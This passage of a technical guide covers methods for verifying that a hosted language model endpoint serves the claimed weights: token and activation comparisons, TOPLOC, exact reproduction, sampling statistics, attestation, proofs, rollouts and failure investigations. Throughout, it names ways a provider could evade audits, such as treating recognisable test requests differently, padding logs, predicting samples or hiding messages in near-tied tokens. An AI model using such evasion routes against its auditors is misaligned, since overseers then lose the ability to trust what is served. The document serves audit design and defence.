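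Under the strict measure, the auditor could not detect a server that used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even after 10,000 tokens, because the honest group included several GPU set-ups and so varied more. A few thousand tokens were enough when the auditor used the same GPU type and software as the provider. Detection also depends on how the auditor combines the scores. In one simulated bug, the server picked one of the model's top two choices at random for 1% of tokens. Averaging the scores did not reveal this, but counting only the largest deviations revealed it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

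The seed also makes the test harder to fool. A simpler test ignores the seed and measures how surprising the served tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by lowering the 4-bit model's temperature until its average matched the genuine model's, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

Token-DiFR adds no computation for the provider, and according to *DiFR*, an auditor with the seeds can check any logged request after the fact. At temperature zero there are no random draws, so anyone with the weights can run the test without the provider's help. However, a provider could pass that test by serving the genuine model only at temperature zero and a different model at other settings. If a small model drafts tokens for the large one to confirm, the log must also record how the server accepted or replaced each draft. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method for this case but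 haven't tested it.

### Comparing internal values

Two models that choose the same token may still differ in their activations, the numbers they compute internally. Activation-DiFR compares these activations. A modern language model produces a vector of at least 4,096 activations for each token, which is too much data to store for every answer. The provider therefore multiplies the vector a by a random matrix P, generated from a shared seed, and records a much shorter vector f = Pa with perhaps eight numbers. The auditor computes the activations â on the trusted copy, multiplies them by P to get f̂ = Pâ, and measures the distance between f and f̂. Such random projections roughly preserve distances, so if a and â are far apart, f and f̂ usually are too.

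Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B output with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 under the strict measure. Four tokens gave perfect separation. Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens. The method doesn't need the sampling seed, but it can't detect a wrong seed or temperature, because neither affects how the model processes a given text.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) describes an earlier method based on the observation that large activations survive rounding better than small ones. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer and encodes their positions and values as a 258-byte polynomial. The auditor recalculates the activations and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ,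 or if the remaining digits differ by too much.

In tests of TOPLOC across GPU types and serving software, honest repeats had at most 28 mismatches. A different model had at least 125, and a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that 8-bit arithmetic is hard to distinguish from 16-bit, and that slight fine-tunes are harder still. Activation-DiFR needs less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. When the server and auditor had different GPUs, it detected the 8-bit cache on Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999 using 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

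*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC in a training project that relied on outside computers to generate text. The project rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones. Verifiers could check a random sample of batches, and the computers' operators didn't know which ones would be checked.

Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC can show that someone ran the right model on the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the answer, then run the large one over the finished text in a single pass to produce the activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider has no motive to do this, since it still has to run the large model. But a single pass is several times as fast as generating the text, so the provider could still save money. Adding Token-DiFR mostly prevents this, because the small model's tokens would also have to match those the large model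 would sample with the same seed.

*SVIP* (2024) lets the customer check an answer without running the large model. The provider returns processed activations with the text, and a small trained model tests whether they fit the request and a secret. The check takes less than 0.01 seconds, wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of honest answers and misses fewer than 3% of substitutions. But Ong and colleagues note that a trusted third party has to train the small model, and that a provider could learn a secret by signing up as a customer. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* tries to fix a weakness in SVIP by having the provider commit to the internal values before the check.

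### Reproducing every bit

Token-DiFR, Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC allow for rounding differences as noise. In June 2026, Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, showed that an auditor can often predict the rounding exactly. This requires the log or the binding record to include:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights in the served number format
- how the provider divided the model between GPUs, both for reading prompts and for generating answers
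- the version of every piece of serving software, including custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If the server processes some prompts while it generates answers to others, it must also record which of the two it was doing for each request and the length of each text. The auditor still needs the seed and sampling settings to reproduce the choice of tokens.

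The auditor doesn't need the same GPU, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. The program reproduced an A100's complete pass through the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B bit for bit. It also exactly matched three other GPU types in tests of individual parts of the model, except for very short inputs on the H100, where NVIDIA's software sometimes switches to a proprietary routine. The H100 gave the same results in confidential mode, so a provider can use this check alongside hardware attestation.

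The server only has to add one hash to each log entry, computed from the model's last-layer values for the answer's final token. These values depend on the calculations before them, so if the auditor's re-run produces the same hash, the whole calculation almost certainly matched.

Exact matching rules out changes that approximate matching must tolerate, such as a fine-tune so light that its answers stay below the Token-DiFR threshold. It can also expose altered serving software or extra requests the provider ran secretly. When Cankaya compared results between A100s and H100s, the difference caused by another 4-bit format was more than 20 times the hardware noise, but the effect of another batch size couldn't be distinguished from that noise. Approximate matching also lets a provider hide messages in its choice between nearly tied tokens, whereas only one token is correct if the auditor knows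 the seed and can reproduce every score.

Even an exact match doesn't rule out a change that leaves the numbers the same. In some tests, batches of four and five requests gave identical results, so an unreported fifth request would have gone unnoticed. For texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed prompts.

Cankaya found that certain routines for integer weights add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, so their results can't be repeated exactly and Arbor would have to avoid them when serving its 8-bit copy. The imitation program covers only NVIDIA hardware and doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although several of these models gave identical results when Cankaya repeated runs on real GPUs. Rounding can differ between reading a text and generating it, so an exact repeat has to follow the server's own steps, which is slower than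 a single pass.

### How many answers to check

Suppose a fraction f of the logged answers are substitutions, and a check detects a substitution with probability d. One randomly chosen check then finds a substitution with probability fd, so n independent checks all find nothing with probability

(1 − fd)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one substitution, the auditor needs this to be at most 0.05, so

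n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − fd)

With f = 0.01 and d = 1, this is 2.9957/0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Substituted answers | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 |

For small f, the number of checks needed is about 3/(fd). It doesn't depend on total traffic, so auditing a billion answers takes no more checks than auditing a million. But the number of substitutions that can go undetected grows with traffic. If Arbor serves 10 million answers a day and substitutes 0.1% of them, 2,995 daily checks will miss all 10,000 substitutions about one day in 20.

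The value of d depends on the method and on the answer. Token-DiFR has little chance of recognising a 4-bit copy from a 20-token answer, so a provider could limit its substitutions to short answers. The auditor should measure d separately for different answer lengths and kinds of substitute. The auditor may also want to sample each large customer separately. If Arbor substitutes every answer to a customer who accounts for 0.1% of traffic, a sample of 299 from the whole log will probably include none of that customer's answers, but a few drawn from the customer's own entries would be enough to detect the substitution.

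The computation is practical even on ordinary processors. Cankaya considers 3,200 checks of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. These checks would give a 96% chance of detecting a 0.1% substitution rate. The basic arithmetic would occupy about three server processors for a day, and Cankaya expects imitating the GPU's rounding to multiply that processor time by at least ten.

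### Setting a threshold for the whole sample

These figures assume that an honest answer never fails. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, 299 checks of an honest provider produce an average of 299 · 0.01 = 2.99 alarms. An auditor who rejects a provider after a single alarm would therefore reject an honest one with probability 1 − 0.99^299, or 95%.

The auditor should instead decide in advance how many alarms the whole sample may contain. An honest provider gets seven or more alarms in 299 checks only about 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable threshold. With that threshold, however, 299 checks are too few. If 1% of answers are substitutions and every one of them triggers an alarm, the expected number of alarms is 299 · (0.01 + 0.99 · 0.01) = 5.95, and the provider reaches seven only about 39% of the time.

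With 2,000 checks, an honest provider averages 20 alarms and the cheating one averages 39.8. A threshold of 29 alarms wrongly rejects the honest provider about 3% of the time and catches the cheating one about 97% of the time. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore raises the number of checks needed from 299 to about 2,000. Exact matching avoids most of this increase, because an honest answer should never fail if the log is accurate.

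To measure the false-alarm rate, the auditor generates answers on trusted machines with the declared settings and scores them as usual. Karvonen and colleagues found that one honest set-up of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did. The auditor must decide whether to accept such a set-up, which would mean accepting the 8-bit cache too.

The auditor could also average the Token-DiFR scores over the whole sample. This works well if Arbor has rounded the weights behind every answer, since 1,000 tokens can be enough to detect the change. Counting failed answers is better for rare substitutions, because if Arbor substitutes 1% of answers, the other 99% dilute the evidence in the average. The auditor can calculate both measures from the same reference runs.

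### Who must be trusted

For a closed model, customers have to trust the auditor who holds the weights, because a dishonest one could report a pass without running anything. If the auditor works on Arbor's machines to prevent leaks, Arbor could interfere with the results unless a trusted execution environment protects the auditor's program. With an open-weight model, several people can re-run the same log entries and compare their scores.

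The log must also be complete. Arbor could leave substituted answers out, or log an answer from the genuine model while the customer received another one. To expose this, the server can give each customer a signed receipt containing a hash of her request and answer, and her software can look for the matching entry under the published root. By the same sampling formula, if Arbor omits 1% of answers, checking 299 randomly chosen receipts will expose the gap with 95% probability, but only if Arbor can't predict which customers will check.

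Arbor could also pad the log with made-up requests that the genuine model had answered. Doubling the log's size this way would halve the share of substitutions and roughly double the number of checks needed. To detect this, the auditor can compare the number of entries and tokens with Arbor's billing records.

Finally, the auditor reads real conversations. The published root reveals nothing useful about them if Arbor adds a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, as with a weight commitment. But the auditor needs the full text of each sampled entry to repeat the request. Arbor can remove names and account numbers from the records around the text, but removing them from the text itself would change the calculation. A protected program could run the checks and release only the scores, so no person sees the conversations. If Arbor lets customers opt out, the audit's result won't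 apply to them, and Arbor could serve them another model's answers without the audit detecting it.

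## Choosing, combining and running the checks

Every method leaves some traffic or some kind of cheating unchecked, so the right choice depends on what the verifier holds and which gap would harm her least.

| Method | What it establishes | Who must be trusted | Who can verify | Do weights stay hidden? | Added cost | Traffic covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference on an integer version | The committed weights give this text | Whoever vouches for the commitment, and the authors of the checking software | Anyone with the request, answer and proof | Yes, if the proof is zero-knowledge | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time of reading a prompt | Proved answers |
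| Spot-checked proof of the floating-point computation | More than half of the computation fits the committed weights, at the default setting | The same people, and whoever sets the rounding limits | Anyone with the request, answer and proof | That is the aim, but the security proof is unfinished | About 100 times generation time on a very small model | Proved answers |
| Hardware attestation with a bound key | The machine on this connection loaded this file and runs this code | The chip maker, the reviewers of the code, and whoever guards the machines | Any customer who connects | Yes | A few per cent of throughput if well configured | Connections that customers check |
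| Reference runs of logged answers | Sampled answers fit the trusted copy | The auditor, and whoever checks that the log is complete | A holder of the weights, prompts and seeds | Not from the auditor | Almost nothing for the provider, one pass per sampled answer for the auditor | The whole log, statistically |
| Statistical tests against a trusted copy | The answers resemble the copy's | Nobody else, if the provider can't recognise the tests | Anyone with the weights | No | Sometimes under a dollar per test | Traffic that the provider treats like the tests |
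| Drift tests | The endpoint behaves as it did before | Whoever served the earlier answers | Any customer | Yes | A few hundred requests | Traffic that the provider treats like the tests |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also describes replicated execution, in which several hosts compute the same answer and a referee settles any dispute. This method needs only one honest host, but it doesn't help with a closed model that only its developer runs.

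### Which method suits which verifier

A customer of a hosted open-weight model should pick a host that offers attestation and use statistical tests as a backup. Because the weights are public, she can calculate the digest that the hardware report should contain without help from an auditor. Her software can then check every connection, and the host loses little speed. Zhou and colleagues cite tests on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs in which confidential mode slowed most requests by less than 7%. Tinfoil (2026), one such host, advertises proof of exactly which model is running and warns that other hosts might quietly round the weights or shorten the context window when traffic is heavy. Tinfoil is describing its own product, so she should still confirm that the signed report includes the weight digest and the connection key.

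Proofs are affordable for an occasional dispute over an important answer, but they are a poor choice for everyday traffic. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, and the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The host would also have to serve Sable's integer version of the model.

If no suitable host offers attestation, she can score the answers she already receives against her own copy. Reference runs at temperature zero expose rounded weights better, but the host may treat those requests differently. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems propose CommitLLM, an intermediate commit-and-audit protocol that lets the host keep its normal GPU serving but still needs its cooperation. Her strongest protection may be that she can move to another host without having to prove anything.

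An auditor who holds a closed model's weights should rely on reference runs of logged answers. These runs test the arithmetic that production uses, have no 1,024-token limit, and can detect 4-bit weights from about 1,000 tokens. A proof would require the provider to serve an integer version of the model to demonstrate something the auditor can recalculate. With reference runs, customers have to take the auditor's word, but attestation can partly fix this. The auditor certifies that digest 52fa belongs to the audited model, and customers check for that digest on their own connections. Attestation also protects customers who opted out of the log.

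Many outside evaluators don't have the weights and only want to know whether the model they tested is the one being sold. Infobae lists this among four uses that Anthropic proposes for FlashProve. For short requests, evaluators could check this with a few proofs from both the test endpoint and the public one, all against the same commitment. But safety tests often involve long conversations, so attesting both endpoints with the same digest is more practical for now.

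A regulator that doubts the provider can't rely on hardware in the provider's building. According to noze, the vendor's declared protection for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. The regulator should demand proofs of randomly selected answers wherever a prover can handle the model. For today's closed models with long contexts, it will usually have to settle for reference runs on machines it controls, and must then protect the weights from theft.

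The regulator can also use legal powers to strengthen the evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives examples of rules that governments might agree on, such as requiring developers to commit every checkpoint, and the software built around it, to at least one independent body and to get approval before deploying a system even internally. A commitment made before deployment stops the provider from deciding later which model the regulator approved. Existing law may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act, and found that none requires that customers be able to verify which model processed their request.

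### A design for ten million requests a day

Suppose Arbor answers 10 million requests a day and wants to convince both its customers and a sceptical regulator. It attests every server, and it proves a random 0.01% of the answers. Each hour runs as follows:

1. Arbor's servers log about 417,000 answers and give each customer a signed receipt. At the end of the hour, Arbor publishes the log's root.
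2. The next scheduled value of a public random beacon selects about 42 entries.
3. Arbor proves those answers in two batches of up to 24.
4. The regulator checks the proofs and publishes the result, including any that Arbor failed to deliver.

That makes 1,000 proofs a day. At FlashProve's reported speed, 1,000 proofs of 1,024 tokens each take about 2.6 H100-hours and fill 19 gigabytes. One H100 is therefore enough, although the machine also needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory, according to Help Net Security. Proving all 10 million answers would require about 1,070 H100s running around the clock.

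If Arbor substituted another model on 1% of requests, the chance that a day's sample would miss every substitution is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Rarer substitutions take longer to find. At 0.1%, a day's sample misses them all 37% of the time and a week's sample about 0.1% of the time. At 0.01%, which is still 1,000 substituted answers a day, a month's sample misses them all 5% of the time.

Solberg reports that one FlashProve commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. At 48 batches a day, Arbor would reach that limit after 39 years. Sable would be a poor fit for this design because about 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights, and Arbor would reach that number in 20 days.

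These figures apply only if Arbor serves the version it can prove, which uses integer arithmetic and deterministic decoding. For FlashProve, arbor-large-3 would also have to be a mixture-of-experts model with about as many active weights as Llama 4 Maverick.

Each request, together with Arbor's hidden instructions, must also fit the prover's window. If 60% of requests are too long, about 600 of the day's 1,000 selected answers can't have a proof, and Arbor should publish them as unproved. If it replaced them with shorter requests, it would still report 1,000 valid proofs while 6 million requests depended on attestation alone. The remaining 400 proofs would have about a 1.8% chance of missing a 1% substitution rate among short requests. Attestable's longer window would help, and Xia and colleagues list its proofs at only 4.4 to 7.9 mebibytes, but its results remain unconfirmed.

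Finally, Arbor must commit to its answers before the beacon selects any. An hour's 42 selections miss a 1% substitution rate about 66% of the time, so a cheating provider would benefit from even one chance to redraw. *Seal, Then Sample* therefore calls for exactly one accepted commitment per request, with any retry tied to the original request, and a beacon round that the provider can't choose. A provider could also claim a technical fault whenever the beacon selected a substituted answer, so the regulator should count missing proofs as failures once they exceed a small number agreed in advance.

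Nobody has tested this combination. Zhou and colleagues examined 120 studies and found none that measured how protections at different layers of a service work together.

### What survives if one part fails

The proofs and the hardware reports protect against different failures. If all 1,000 proofs succeed, the regulator can be 95% confident that Arbor substituted less than 0.3% of that day's provable answers, even without trusting the hardware reports.

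| What fails | What Arbor can no longer show | What it can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forges hardware reports | Anything about long requests or individual connections | The 0.3% limit on substitutions among provable answers |
| The server code secretly forwards some prompts | Which model answers on an attested connection | The 0.3% limit on substitutions among provable answers |
| The proof checker accepts false proofs | The 0.3% limit | Each checked connection ends at a machine that loaded digest 52fa |
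| The log is incomplete, or Arbor can predict the selection | The 0.3% limit | The proved answers are genuine, and so are the checked connections |
| Someone falsely links the lineage to the served copy | How anyone trained the served model | The attested machines run the file with digest 52fa |
| The lineage proofs are wrong | The training history | The endpoint serves the committed final checkpoint |

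The checks in the first row share a weakness that is easy to miss. Arbor used measured programs in trusted hardware to link the lineage's commitment to digest 7c1e, and 7c1e to 52fa. If it also used one to link 52fa to the prover's commitment, anyone who can forge hardware reports could fake all three links. If Arbor could forge them, it could give the regulator 1,000 valid proofs a day for a cheaper model unrelated to the lineage. The regulator should have an auditor recompute the links from the weights for each release. This should take hours at most, and the proofs would no longer depend on the hardware.

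### Releases, replicas and resellers

A binding record describes a service at one time and in one place, but services change every week. Most of the resulting gaps can arise without anyone making a false statement.

When Arbor releases a new checkpoint, it signs a new record, but its servers can't all switch at once. If the old record expires at midnight, servers still waiting for the update will fail the check even if Arbor is acting honestly. If Arbor lists both digests as valid for a month, it could serve the new checkpoint to auditors and the old one to everyone else, and every report would still contain an approved digest. Arbor should therefore list both digests only for a short, fixed period, and each receipt should include the digest of the checkpoint that produced the answer.

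The deadline has to be realistic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company began fixing a routing fault in Claude Sonnet 4 on 4 September 2025 and finished on its own platform and Google Cloud's Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Amazon Bedrock by 18 September. Customers of the same model could get different versions of the service during those two weeks.

Replicas in other regions may run on different chips. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. Song notes that attestation based on confidential GPUs doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium. A provider with the same mix could publish valid attestation reports for its NVIDIA machines and have no comparable evidence for the rest. The record should list every region and chip type with its share of traffic, and include a separate served-copy digest wherever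 the file format differs.

When another cloud resells a model, it creates a new endpoint that the developer's record doesn't mention, often under a different model name. Results from one channel may not apply to another. Anthropic's routing fault affected up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on the company's own platform, but peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Even a perfect check of 1,000 random answers would have missed the fault 16% of the time on Bedrock at the peak, and almost certainly on Vertex AI. Each reseller needs its own sample and its own binding record, signed by the reseller and the developer.

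Fallback is harder to control because the provider declares it openly. Arbor's record allows arbor-small-2 to answer flagged prompts. If Arbor adjusted its classifier to flag 20% of prompts instead of 1%, it could have the small model answer 2 million requests a day without breaking any published statement. The record should therefore cap the fallback's share of traffic, and the server should label fallback answers so that customers and auditors can count them.

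After a bad release, Arbor may need to go back to the previous weights within minutes. Each rollback should get a new record with its own start and end times, even though the digest is old. If old digests stayed permanently valid for emergencies, Arbor could serve an outdated model whenever that was convenient.

Gaps in the evidence are hardest to notice when they come from an expired record. Arbor's record ends on 31 October. If nobody renews it, November's traffic has no evidence behind it, but the log contains no false or contradictory entry and October's evidence is still valid. Monitors that search the log for conflicting records won't detect the gap, so they also need an alert for missing records.

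### When a check fails

A failed check shows that something differs from the claim, but not what or why. The investigation should go in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. The auditor saves the request, answer, seed, receipt, log entry, hardware report and binding record. The provider records the server's software versions and batch sizes, and hashes the loaded weights before anyone restarts the machine. If the auditor suspects deliberate cheating, it should secure its own copies before it contacts the provider.
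2. Repeat the check on the saved evidence, preferably with a second program, to rule out a fault in the checking software. Then run the request again on the same server and on others.
3. Take a larger random sample and sort the failures by date, region, chip type, answer length and customer.
4. Compare the pattern with the possible causes.
5. Disclose what the evidence supports.

The table shows how to distinguish the causes. An auditor shouldn't decide from the loaded digest alone, because the digest can be correct while the server still produces wrong answers.

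| Cause | Loaded weight digest | Typical pattern in reference runs | Test that can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical noise | Correct | Small differences where two tokens nearly tie, at the rate measured on honest servers | The differences disappear when the auditor matches the GPU, software and batch size |
| Serving fault | Usually correct | Large errors in some answers, often on one platform or after one update | The errors stop when the provider reverses the update |
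| Undisclosed precision change | Wrong if the provider rounded the weights, correct if it rounded only stored attention values | Small errors in nearly every answer from the affected servers | A copy rounded in the same way reproduces the answers |
| Another model | Wrong, or the machine supplies no report | Large errors throughout the affected answers | Another model fits the answers much better |

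Anthropic's account is a useful test of this procedure because three faults overlapped in August and September 2025 and produced different symptoms on different platforms.

In the routing fault, short requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a context window of one million tokens. Anthropic doesn't specify whether those servers held different weights. With attestation, a customer could have noticed an unexpected digest of the weights or settings. But if a binding record had listed both the usual configuration and the long-context one under the name Sonnet 4, all the customer's checks would have succeeded. A record with several configurations therefore has to include which requests each one may answer.

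The second fault was a wrong setting on TPU servers. It sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai word could appear in the middle of an English answer. A reference run would have shown that most tokens fitted the model well and a few were almost impossible. That pattern suggests a serving fault, because rounded weights cause many small differences and a different model usually causes mismatches throughout an answer.

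The third fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. It began because parts of the system calculated the same probabilities with 16 bits and others with 32, which gave different results for the most probable token. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. This bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

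The second step of the procedure can miss a fault like this, because the same request may work when the auditor repeats it. A reference run that copies the production software exactly could even reproduce the bug, and the two wrong answers would then match. Anthropic's test code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a reference run on independent software had a better chance of exposing the fault. An auditor needs one run that copies production closely, to explain numerical noise, and another that shares as little software with production as possible.

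Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change on that model anyway. An auditor who suspects a fault but cannot reproduce it should report it as suspected and should not clear the model.

The company's own checks missed the problems partly because its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. A provider can prepare for such limits by agreeing in advance who may open a sealed log entry after a failed check and under what conditions.

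### What to disclose

Customers need an early warning, even before anyone knows the cause. The warning should name the affected model, endpoints and dates, and say that an investigation is under way. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log for the same faults, shows that on 12 September the company said it had identified the causes and would publish a technical report. It published the report on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

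The full report should give the share of requests affected on each channel, the dates of each fix, and which faults are confirmed and which are only suspected. It should also state whether the weights were ever wrong and which binding records were false as a result. The share of customers affected matters too. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because their follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server.

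An auditor should accuse a provider of deliberate substitution only if the evidence points to intent. A wrong digest is not enough, because a routing error can produce one. Customers' receipts that don't match the log are much more suspicious, as are substitutions that are common in ordinary traffic but absent from requests the provider could recognise as tests. The auditor can publish the substitution rates for both kinds of request without releasing any customer's conversation.

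### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer should apply the list to each endpoint and model name separately. If the answer to any of the first five questions is no, the reviewer should reject the claim that the endpoint serves the final checkpoint.

1. Does the claim name the endpoint, model, dates, served copy and exceptions, and does the public log contain a current record for them with no conflicting one?
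2. Can the reviewer check every link from the lineage's final commitment to the served copy and, if the provider offers proofs of inference, to the prover's commitment?
3. Does some of the evidence concern live connections or answers, and not only a stored file?
4. Did the reviewer get the expected digest or commitment from a trusted source other than the service under test?
5. If the evidence depends on sampling, did the provider commit to the answers before anyone could know the selection?

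If the answer to any of the remaining questions is no, the reviewer should narrow the claim or lower their confidence in it.

6. Does the evidence cover every region, chip type and reseller, and both short and long requests?
7. Do the published results include missing proofs, requests too long to prove and refused hardware reports?
8. Does the provider state the smallest substitution rate that the sample would probably detect?
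9. Has the auditor measured false alarms on honest servers and missed detections on the most similar cheaper copy?
10. Do customers compare their receipts with the log, without the provider knowing who will check?
11. Does the record cap the fallback's share of traffic, and does the server label each fallback answer?
12. Would the remaining evidence still support the claim if someone could forge hardware reports?
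13. Will somebody receive an alert when a record expires or the chip maker revokes firmware?
14. Have the provider and auditor agreed who preserves the evidence after a failed check, who may read it, and when they must tell customers?
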